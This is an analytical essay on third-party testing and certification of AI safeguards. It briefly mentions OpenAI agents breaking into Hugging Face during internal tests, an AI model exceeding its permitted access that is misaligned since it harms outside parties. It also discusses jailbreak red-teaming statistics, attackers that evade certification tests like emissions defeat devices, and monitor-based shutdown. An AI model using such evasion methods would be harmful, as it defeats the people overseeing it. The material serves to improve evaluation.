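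The withdrawn results are a good argument for letting vendors check configurations. An independent tester made a serious mistake, the vendor noticed, and getting a correction took two years. They also show how much pressure a vendor can apply, since few small labs could afford two years of litigation even when their results are right.

### One-sided corrections

A right of reply mostly corrects the errors that hurt the party replying. Suppose a product catches 950 of 1,000 samples, but the lab records ten of the catches as misses and ten of the misses as catches. These mistakes cancel out, so the score is still a correct 95%. If the vendor then disputes only the ten catches recorded as misses, the product's score rises to 96%, and its recorded misses fall from 50 to 40. An equally good product whose vendor couldn't afford the dispute service would stay at 95%.

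Testers should still allow disputes, because real mistakes don't cancel out so neatly. A lab that forgets to switch on a protection layer will record false misses and hardly any false catches. But testers should also look for false catches, for instance by rechecking some catches as carefully as they recheck disputed misses. AMTSO also allows testers to show every vendor the full data before publication, so rivals could challenge each other's false catches.

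The standard is also somewhat one-sided about anomalies. If a product behaves very strangely in a test, the tester must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. AMTSO's examples are a drop in detection from 90% to 0% and a program that fails to start. They don't include an unexpected improvement, although one led AV-TEST to catch Tencent.

Advance notice also has both benefits and harms. It gives a vendor time to supply the right version and point out flaws in the plan, but also time to prepare for the test. The anti-malware record suggests that the harm depends mainly on what the notice reveals. A vendor that knows only the date can put extra staff on duty, which does less harm than having the test files in advance, as vendors did with the WildList.

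### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

AMTSO has begun to include AI in its guidance. According to its *Documents* page, on 2 September 2026 it adopted guidelines for testing "agentic security products" and extended its framework for evaluating sandboxes to "LLM-as-sample", where the suspicious object being examined is a language model instead of a file. This guidance is for people who test security products. It does not govern the terms between AI developers and the people who assess them, which so far the developers mostly write themselves.

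OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions the safety case sets. Another area is safeguards, including whether they withstand jailbreaks.

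Giving a developer time to fix a flaw before publication is easier to justify in an AI safety test than in a virus test, because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers immediately. But by the time the report comes out, the flaw may be gone, or the developer may have blocked only the assessor's prompts. AISI could not check which had happened with GPT-5.5. Assessors can deal with this by reporting the original result and its date, and whether they tested the fix with new attacks.

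In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its pilot lasts six weeks and examines OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

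| Question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace but pays no fee |
| Who chooses the staff? | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Who decides on access? | OpenAI, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| Who controls the report? | Transluce, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions |
| What must stay unpublished? | Any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally |
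| Who sees everything? | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Much of this is good by AMTSO's measures. Transluce discloses the funding, the conditions and the tested company's influence, and it has somewhere to take a disagreement. Refusing a fee is less of a protection than it seems, because OpenAI controls access to its unreleased models, which Transluce needs more than money and cannot buy. An anti-malware lab, by contrast, can normally buy a licence for a product even if the vendor dislikes the lab.

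The restriction on internal models also keeps some of the most important results from the public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in July that a badly behaved model can already cause harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Transluce will examine at least one internal model, but its findings won't be made public.

Apollo's terms differ in some details. It has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This clause is valuable, although the evidence for an unfavourable finding can be confidential. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it,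 Apollo may say so.

Goodfire is less clearly an outsider. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz welcomed the help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the purchase down, which counts in its favour, but readers of its findings would still want to know about the offer.

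Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wanted interviews because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

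Some limits are reasonable, since internal messages contain personal matters and trade secrets. But an assessor who sees only what the company selects faces a version of the golden-sample problem. The labs could compare Qihoo's submitted product with the one customers had, but an assessor who can't talk freely to staff has far fewer ways to find out whether the selected records are typical.

### Staying on the developer's good side

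Most outside testers have much less access than the four embedded groups. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reported that some testers had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can send, so they reach the limit before finishing a large test.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a hacking test around serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and it would lose much of its value once the flaws became public. One AI company suggested that its model could look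 for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but irresponsible.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced these limits to developers granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Even if a developer makes no threats, a tester that expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to choose milder words or a less awkward question, and nobody outside could tell if it did. Anti-malware labs that depend on vendors' entry fees face similar pressure, but a lab that loses one vendor still has the others, while only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models.

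### Who counts as independent

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
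2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

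The accord is one page long, excluding signatures, so it leaves a lot out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

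Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and each of these requirements would make its services more valuable. The article praises AIUC-1, which Schellman is accredited to audit. Still, the criticism of the accord is correct, and AMTSO's standard shows that the missing definitions can be written. Accreditation is the proposal that needs the most care, because rules modelled on financial and security auditing could favour large assurance firms over research groups such as METR and Apollo, which have more experience of how models misbehave. Desai accepts that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

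An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement creates demand for audits, but the anti-malware record suggests that the strictest auditor may struggle to find clients if developers can choose and pay their own auditors.

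Licensing auditors is one possible answer. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would allow only a licensed "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to audit a frontier developer. The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. Judging whether a framework is adequate is harder than confirming that a company follows its own procedures, and closer to what the public wants to know. A bad auditor could also lose its licence as well as a client. Anti-malware testing has never had this sanction, because AMTSO confirms individual tests and can't stop a bad lab from working. But whoever issues the licences would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient audit, and most of the experts work for developers or for the firms applying.

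The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, advises lawmakers to consider more than whether assessors are independent. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and add more kinds of expertise, but that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to measure. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that assessments should be designed so that they don't overlook the most important ways that harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

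Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, however honest the auditors were. For lawmakers, the power to set an audit's scope therefore matters at least as much as who pays for the audit.

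## What can a test establish against an attacker who adapts?

An audit's evidence comes from a limited number of attacks tried over a limited time, however independent the auditor and however broad the audit. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks on a model and all fail, that is good news, but it establishes less than most buyers would assume.

### A thousand attacks without a success

Let *p* be the share of attacks in some pool that would work. If the tester draws *n* attacks from the pool at random, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops below 5% when *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 attacks, the threshold is about 0.3%.

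| Attacks tried, none successful | Highest success rate the result allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

This bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool. In the July 2026 study behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, the pool held more than 100 million combinations of mostly public techniques. If every combination were equally likely to be drawn, 1,000 drawn attacks could all fail and the pool could still contain about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, including any that someone invents later.

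Attackers don't choose attacks at random. Suppose a pool of 100,000 attacks contains 100 that work, all in one family of 2,000 related attacks. A tester who draws 1,000 attacks at random from the pool has a 37% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who has heard that this family works on similar models will try only that family and need about 20 attempts on average to find one that works.

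### Claims that a test can only refute

More attacks lower the bound, but no number of them can prove that a system is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that calling a system secure means claiming that something bad will never happen, which nobody can observe. One successful attack refutes the claim, but a year without one doesn't prove it, because an attack could still succeed later.

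Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, was more interested in what follows for security advice. If nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, because that would take a system known to be secure without it. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the advice to choose a longer one, since his account could still be broken into. The list of measures said to be necessary therefore grows as new attacks appear, and no observation can justify removing one.

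AI safeguards could grow in the same way. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI described asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The system treated this as a biology question and switched to a weaker model. Anthropic can count the harmless questions that its filters catch, but it can't prove that looser filters would be safe.

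Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim would be false. "None of these 1,000 attacks works on most of these requests this week" meets that requirement, unlike "This model is secure", and is close to what careful testers put in their certificates. However, an attacker can step outside the conditions of the narrower claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as normal, and suggests that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account, with each counterexample leading to a revised claim. On that view, a broken certificate is still useful if the tester revises the claim and the developer does more than block the one attack.

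### An attacker who waits

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who knows about the certificate and can interfere with an AI system, but leaves it alone until the tester has certified it. Until then, the system behaves exactly as it would with no attacker, so no test during that period can detect the attacker, however long or clever the test is. Singh, a researcher at Fujitsu, compares this to the "defeat devices" in cars that met emissions limits during official tests and exceeded them on the road.

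The possible damage has a simple formula. Suppose the certificate permits *H* tasks without further inspection. Tasks go wrong at a rate *p* normally and *v* under attack, and the tester certifies at least a share *c* of systems that nobody is attacking. The attacker can then cause, on average, at least this many extra failures:

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × *c*

With 1,000 tasks, failure rates of 1% and 21%, and a tester who passes 95% of unattacked systems, there are 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 190 extra failures. The test affects this number only through *c*, the share of unattacked systems that pass. A tester could therefore reduce the damage by refusing certificates to more good systems, but not by designing a better test.

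Singh also tried this on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. Singh then continued each one twice from the same point, once with interference and once without. With interference, 96 of 192 tasks ended in a security violation. Without it, none of 191 did, and one more timed out.

The result assumes that the attacker can see that the tester has issued the certificate and still has access to the system afterwards. It also assumes that the tester can't withdraw the certificate and that nobody inspects the system later. The assumptions about the attacker are easier to meet than they sound. Companies advertise their certificates, and someone who plants instructions in emails to a company's AI agent has no reason to send any to the testing laboratory.

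The tester can address the other assumptions. In another experiment, Singh added a monitor that checked each task's outcome and permanently shut the agent down once enough evidence of trouble had accumulated. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current reading. Some of that drop came from stopping work, since the agents completed only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average, but violations per task carried out also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31.

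### Cost to break

A tester who can't promise that nobody will break a system may still be able to estimate how much effort breaking it would take. Computer security researchers had this idea long before anyone was testing language models. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which students tried to break into a system and needed about four hours on average.

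*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already reasoned this way, by estimating what an attacker with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods would spend. If breaking a system costs at least $1,000, it should be safe to protect $100 with it, unless a thief can reuse the attack on ten or more victims.

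Schechter proposed to measure this cost with rewards. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, the cost to break that product is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. If the company offers $5,000 for attacks on its own product, fixes every reported flaw and eventually receives no more reports, Schechter would conclude that the cost is at least $5,000. This second conclusion is much less certain than the first, because reports may stop when people lose interest. Lie and Satyanarayanan also proposed public challenges as a way to compare systems against a determined attacker, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*.

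For AI models, testers have used a narrower measure, the average number of dollars an attacker using one stated method would spend before succeeding. Herley's asymmetry still applies. A low figure is strong evidence of weakness, because someone has actually carried out the attack, but a high figure applies only to that method, and another may cost far less.

The average cost of a successful attack also doesn't show how often an attacker will succeed for much less. If success costs $278 on average and every attempt is equally likely to succeed, an attacker with only $50 will still get through about one time in six.

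### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI used this measure in July 2026 to compare the safeguards of four leading models. The researchers built the attacks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. The researchers tried all 1,500 on each model in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

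Each area had 72 harmful requests. Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so an attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in an area, and then on 12 of 24. Only attacks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
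|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 (estimated) |

Random attacks poorly represent an attacker who chooses which attacks to use. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert achieved these results without tuning the attacks to a particular model.

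Neither of the weaker models had a universal jailbreak in biology. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that this was because developers had started with biology, where the line between harmful and harmless questions is also clearer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area. According to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area.

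The biology result also depends on the grading. The researchers used AI graders and checked 600 of their verdicts by hand. The graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% mark. The graders probably missed borderline answers more often than blatant ones, and they did find universal biology jailbreaks in an older version of Grok. Still, the zeros in biology are less certain than the rest of the table suggests.

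### Where the $14,200 comes from

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers divided what they had spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. They found none for the other two models, so they used the rule of three, which replaces the zero with three, the highest expected number of successes that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none. With three successes among 1,000 candidates, an attacker would have to test about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a lower bound on the cost per jailbreak, which in this study was about $14,200.

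So the figure depends heavily on how much testing the researchers did. If they had tried ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been roughly ten times higher, with no change in the models. The study gives the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in all five areas. This doesn't show that the two are equally well protected in biology, or that $14,200 is enough to buy a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

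The $14,200 bound is a 95% confidence lower limit on what an attacker would have to spend on average, though Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If working jailbreaks were as common as the bound allows, an attacker with a tenth of that money would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

### A minimum standard

The study used only attacks fixed in advance, which is an important limitation. It left out adaptive attacks, the kind that succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' retest, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. The researchers also tried their attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI's experts had found one in six hours, before OpenAI updated the safeguards.

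Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At $150 an hour, a plausible rate, two weeks of work would cost $12,000. That is less than the $14,200 meant as a lower bound, because the expert would use a different method.

The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and they tested the models only in chat, not as agents. Their prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

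FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets it to give practical help with hacking or with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If a model fails, its developer has left open weaknesses that competitors have already closed. Passing is "not a certificate of safety", according to the announcement. Bontchev gave buyers similar advice about the WildList. The advice is sounder here because an anti-virus product could fail the old VB100 over a single file, while a model fails this test only if one attack works on at least 54 of 72 requests.

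### From one version to the next

The researchers tested Grok 4.3 and then Grok 4.5. In biology, the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more, and the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall. A buyer who judged Grok 4.5 by Grok 4.3's results would have been too pessimistic about biology and, if anything, too optimistic about the other areas.

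The other results changed less. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in this test, and neither did the newer models from the same companies. A weakness can last too. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for one model worked unchanged on its successor. The only way to know which results would carry over was to run the test again.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, and at least three of the four models now have successors. The newer public figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which instead reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra was better protected, but we can't tell from them whether it costs more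 to break than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### A price or a pass mark?

Attack tools get cheaper, but publishing the price of a jailbreak can at least help readers update the estimate as that happens. Suppose a test of Larch, the invented assistant, finds that each attempt costs $0.40, that checking a candidate jailbreak takes 20 attempts, and that one candidate in 1,000 works. A jailbreak then costs $8,000 on average. The table adds one change at a time.

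| What changes | Average cost of finding a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $8,000 |
| Each attempt becomes half as expensive | $4,000 |
| Attackers need only 8 attempts per candidate | $1,600 |
| Attackers find a method where one candidate in 50 works | $80 |

A certificate that reports a price stays useful longer than one that reports only a pass when known attacks get cheaper, but hardly any longer when attackers invent new ones. If the tester published the three components, a customer could work out the second row from a price list, without a new test. If the certificate recorded only that Larch had passed a $5,000 minimum, the customer couldn't tell whether it had passed by $1 or by $1 million, and so couldn't tell when it would no longer pass. But the largest drop, in the last row, comes from a new idea, and no customer could have calculated it from the old figures.

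In FAR.AI's data, a more efficient search greatly reduces the estimated cost of an attack. For hacking requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues estimated a cost of $6,200 if the attacker fully tests every candidate, and $581 if the attacker uses the same attacks but drops weak candidates early. The study labels safeguards "Strong" above $5,000 and "Moderate" from $500 to $5,000, so Gemini 3.1 Pro drops a grade solely because of an assumption about how the attacker searches. The ranking was much more stable, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried. This is a reason to trust such a study's ranking more than its dollar figures, and to be especially wary of a pass mark set in dollars.

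Prices also have problems that better estimates wouldn't fix. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker gets it free. A thief won't spend $1,000 to steal $100, but someone planning a mass killing isn't seeking a profit, so nobody can say what price would deter them. A price also leaves out what the attacker gets for the money. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a grading scale for jailbreaks with criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft. A tester could publish such a grade beside a price.

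Better safeguards could raise the price of a successful attack even as attack tools improve. Gleave worked on such attacks for a decade and long doubted that anyone would solve the problem, but now thinks defenders have the advantage when someone wants detailed help over a long conversation, because the model has to keep cooperating for thousands of words without triggering a monitor. Gleave is less hopeful about requests that look the same whether the purpose is good or bad, which are common in hacking. If Gleave is right, the price of breaking a model's biology safeguards could keep rising while its hacking safeguards stay cheap to break, and a single price for the whole model would hide the difference.

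## How can a certificate be kept current?

Someone has to decide how long buyers should rely on any certificate. A tester can set an expiry date, retest when the system changes, keep replacing the attacks in the test, suspend the certificate when someone breaks the system, or monitor the system in use. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to settle this at the start, so their framework requires an assurance plan that covers how the developer will keep the evidence up to date while the system is in service.

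### The renewal rules in 2026

Most current schemes follow a fixed schedule. The AIUC-1 rules below come from AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The AILuminate rules come from Ghosh, Luger and colleagues' *AILuminate* (2025), and the audit cycle for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from an outline by the accounting firm KPMG (2026). The last three rows are anti-malware tests, for comparison.

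| Scheme | What it examines | Renewal rule |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | Outside tests at least every three months, full reassessment every year |
| MLCommons AILuminate | One chatbot | A result is obsolete once MLCommons withdraws that version of the benchmark, and a changed system counts as untested |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Surveillance audits in years two and three, new certification in year four |
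| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | New assessment after a "substantial modification"; certificates from outside bodies last at most four or five years |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| US voluntary framework | Hacking ability of new models | Tests before release, if the developer agrees |
| AV-TEST | Windows products for home users | New test every two months |
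| AV-Comparatives | Products for home users | Live web addresses from February to May and July to October; stored malware in March and September |
| VB100 | Detection of malicious files | New test every three months by default |

AIUC-1 requires outside tests as often as VB100 does. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, a certificate is valid for 12 months, but a company must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it. The tests' subjects include harmful answers, invented facts and misuse of tools. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, AIUC-1 asks companies to "implement or document guardrails", so a buyer can't assume that the quarterly tests cover it.

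Annual audits are slow compared with the release of new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an audit of one version could be two versions behind within six months. Annual audits suit procedures better, which is also why ISO/IEC 42001 can work on a three-year cycle.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the US framework in August, after an executive order in June. This framework instead tests models before public release, to measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A good result would provide little evidence of how well a model's safeguards will hold up after release.

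### Choosing an expiry date

An expiry date is the simplest design, because it works even if nobody notices that anything has gone wrong. VB100's old 180-day limit was an example. But a certificate can easily go out of date before it expires, and the developer can use the expiry date to plan when to prepare.

The right interval depends on how quickly new attacks appear. Suppose a new jailbreak that would make Larch fail its test appears at random times, once every six months on average (an invented figure). The chance that none has appeared after *t* months is e^(−*t*/6), which is 61% after three months and 14% after a year.

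Those figures describe the certificate's last day, and the certificate is more likely to be true earlier on. If tests are *T* months apart and the developer fixes every new jailbreak on the day of the next test, the share of days on which no new jailbreak works is (1 − e^(−*T*/6))/(*T*/6). Fixes usually take longer, so the last column allows a month for them. Both calculations assume that the developer learns about new jailbreaks only from the tester.

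| Time between tests | Chance of no new jailbreak by the last day | Days without a working jailbreak, immediate fixes | Days without a working jailbreak, fixes take a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 92% | 78% |
| 3 months | 61% | 79% | 67% |
| 6 months | 37% | 63% | 54% |
| 12 months | 14% | 43% | 37% |

The developer might also hear about jailbreaks from people other than the tester. If someone reports each one as soon as it appears, and the developer fixes it a month later, no new jailbreak works on 85% of days (e^(−1/6)), regardless of how often the tester returns. Fixing each one in half a month raises this to 92%. A yearly test with a good reporting channel therefore protects customers better than a quarterly test without one. This assumes that attackers keep no jailbreaks secret. If they keep half of the new ones secret until a tester finds them, the share of days without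 a working new jailbreak is 54% with yearly tests and 75% with quarterly ones.

To choose an interval, the tester also needs to know what testing and failure cost. Suppose each test costs $50,000, each month with a working jailbreak does $100,000 of harm, and jailbreaks are fixed as soon as a test finds them. Tests and harm together then cost about $58,000 a month with monthly testing, $38,000 with quarterly testing, and $61,000 with yearly testing. Quarterly testing is the cheapest of the three with these numbers, but a model that could help someone start an epidemic would justify much more frequent tests.

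The calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that every test finds every new jailbreak and that jailbreaks appear at a steady rate, when they probably come in bursts after a new model is released or someone publishes a new technique. It also assumes that the certificate was true when it was issued. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a certificate stating that none existed would have been false from the start. The calculation suits a narrower claim, such as that no publicly known jailbreak works on most of the test's requests.

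### Retesting after a change

An expiry date doesn't account for updates. If Larch's developer replaces the model the day after the test, the certificate stays valid until it expires. The remedy is to require a new test after certain changes.

AIUC recommends that financial institutions agree in advance on a list of changes that should trigger a reassessment, and suggests ten groups. These include changes to the underlying model or its safety settings, the developer's standing instructions, the tools the system can use, and how much money it can move without approval. One group covers events outside the system, such as new threats and near misses. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one, if the institution can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. An agent that gains a payment tool would need new tests of how it uses the tool, but perhaps not of how it stores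 customer data.

AIUC-1 gives the developer more freedom than this. A certified company must document which changes need formal review or approval, and test those changes internally before deploying them. An outside tester might not examine them until the next quarterly round.

AILuminate is much stricter. A developer can advertise a result only if the system's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), standing instructions and safety features match those in the test. Even a new standing instruction makes it an untested system. MLCommons can check this with technical measures and periodic declarations from developers, and can permanently ban a system for breaking the rule. The rule keeps the advertised claim accurate, but if a developer adjusts its instructions every week, each result would be valid for only a week.

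The EU's AI Act falls between the two. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. A provider whose system keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes don't require a new assessment. This avoids constant retesting, but a broad description could exempt many changes. Nobody will know for some time how the rule works in practice, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

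A rule that ignores small changes lets them add up. Suppose Larch needs a new test only if an update raises its attack success rate by more than one percentage point. Five updates that each add 0.8 points would take the rate from 3% to 7%, past the 5% limit, without triggering a new test. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one the tester certified, not with the previous one.

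The developer may also fail to report a change, or not know about it. Many AI products run on another company's model, which that company can update on its own servers. AIUC suggests contracts that require suppliers to announce changes. A tester could also send the live system the same few hundred harmless prompts every week and look for a shift in the answers. This would be cheap, but a model's answers to the same prompt vary anyway, so small changes would be hard to spot.

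Retesting only when the system changes would not have helped Larch in April, when only the attacks had changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* address this by calling for an independent audit at least once every 12 months, and further audits after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

### Replacing the questions

The value of a retest depends on the quality of its prompts, as Larch's renewal in July showed. AILuminate has 12,000 official prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret, and 12,000 practice prompts for developers. MLCommons also commissioned reserve prompts, which it can add to the official set or use to check whether a system is overfitted to the old ones.

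That check needs many prompts. Suppose a system gives unacceptable answers to 1.0% of the official prompts and 1.5% of fresh ones. With 1,000 fresh prompts, the typical error from chance is about 0.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck. With 12,000, it is about 0.14 points, and the difference is convincing. But the tester has used up 12,000 reserve prompts on one check.

The test prompts are used up because the developer may now have them. To test a commercial model, MLCommons normally has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among many ways the benchmark could go wrong. One remedy they list is for the developer's engineers to confirm that they will not record the prompts, but this requires trusting the company being tested.

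Reserve prompts stay unfamiliar, but they still go out of date. MLCommons invites outsiders to submit new attacks for its jailbreak benchmark. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 and update it regularly afterwards, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft. The WildList also fell behind its publication schedule. Such delays give developers longer to learn the old attacks.

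If the questions keep changing, this year's score can't be compared directly with last year's. A partial solution is to keep a fixed core of questions alongside the fresh ones. The core shows the trend, but developers gradually learn it, so only the fresh questions should decide who passes. The tester can also run the old version of the system on the new test. Suppose Larch's attack success rate was 3% last year and is 6% this year on a harder test. If last year's version has a rate of 10% on the new test, the current version is better. The tester needs a copy of the old system to make this comparison, so developers would have to keep one available after customers had moved on.

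Sorting attacks by type also helps. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a jailbreak-testing method that begins by classifying attacks. A tester can then replace every role-play prompt with a new one while keeping the share of role-play prompts the same, so that a change in the score doesn't just reflect a different mix of attacks.

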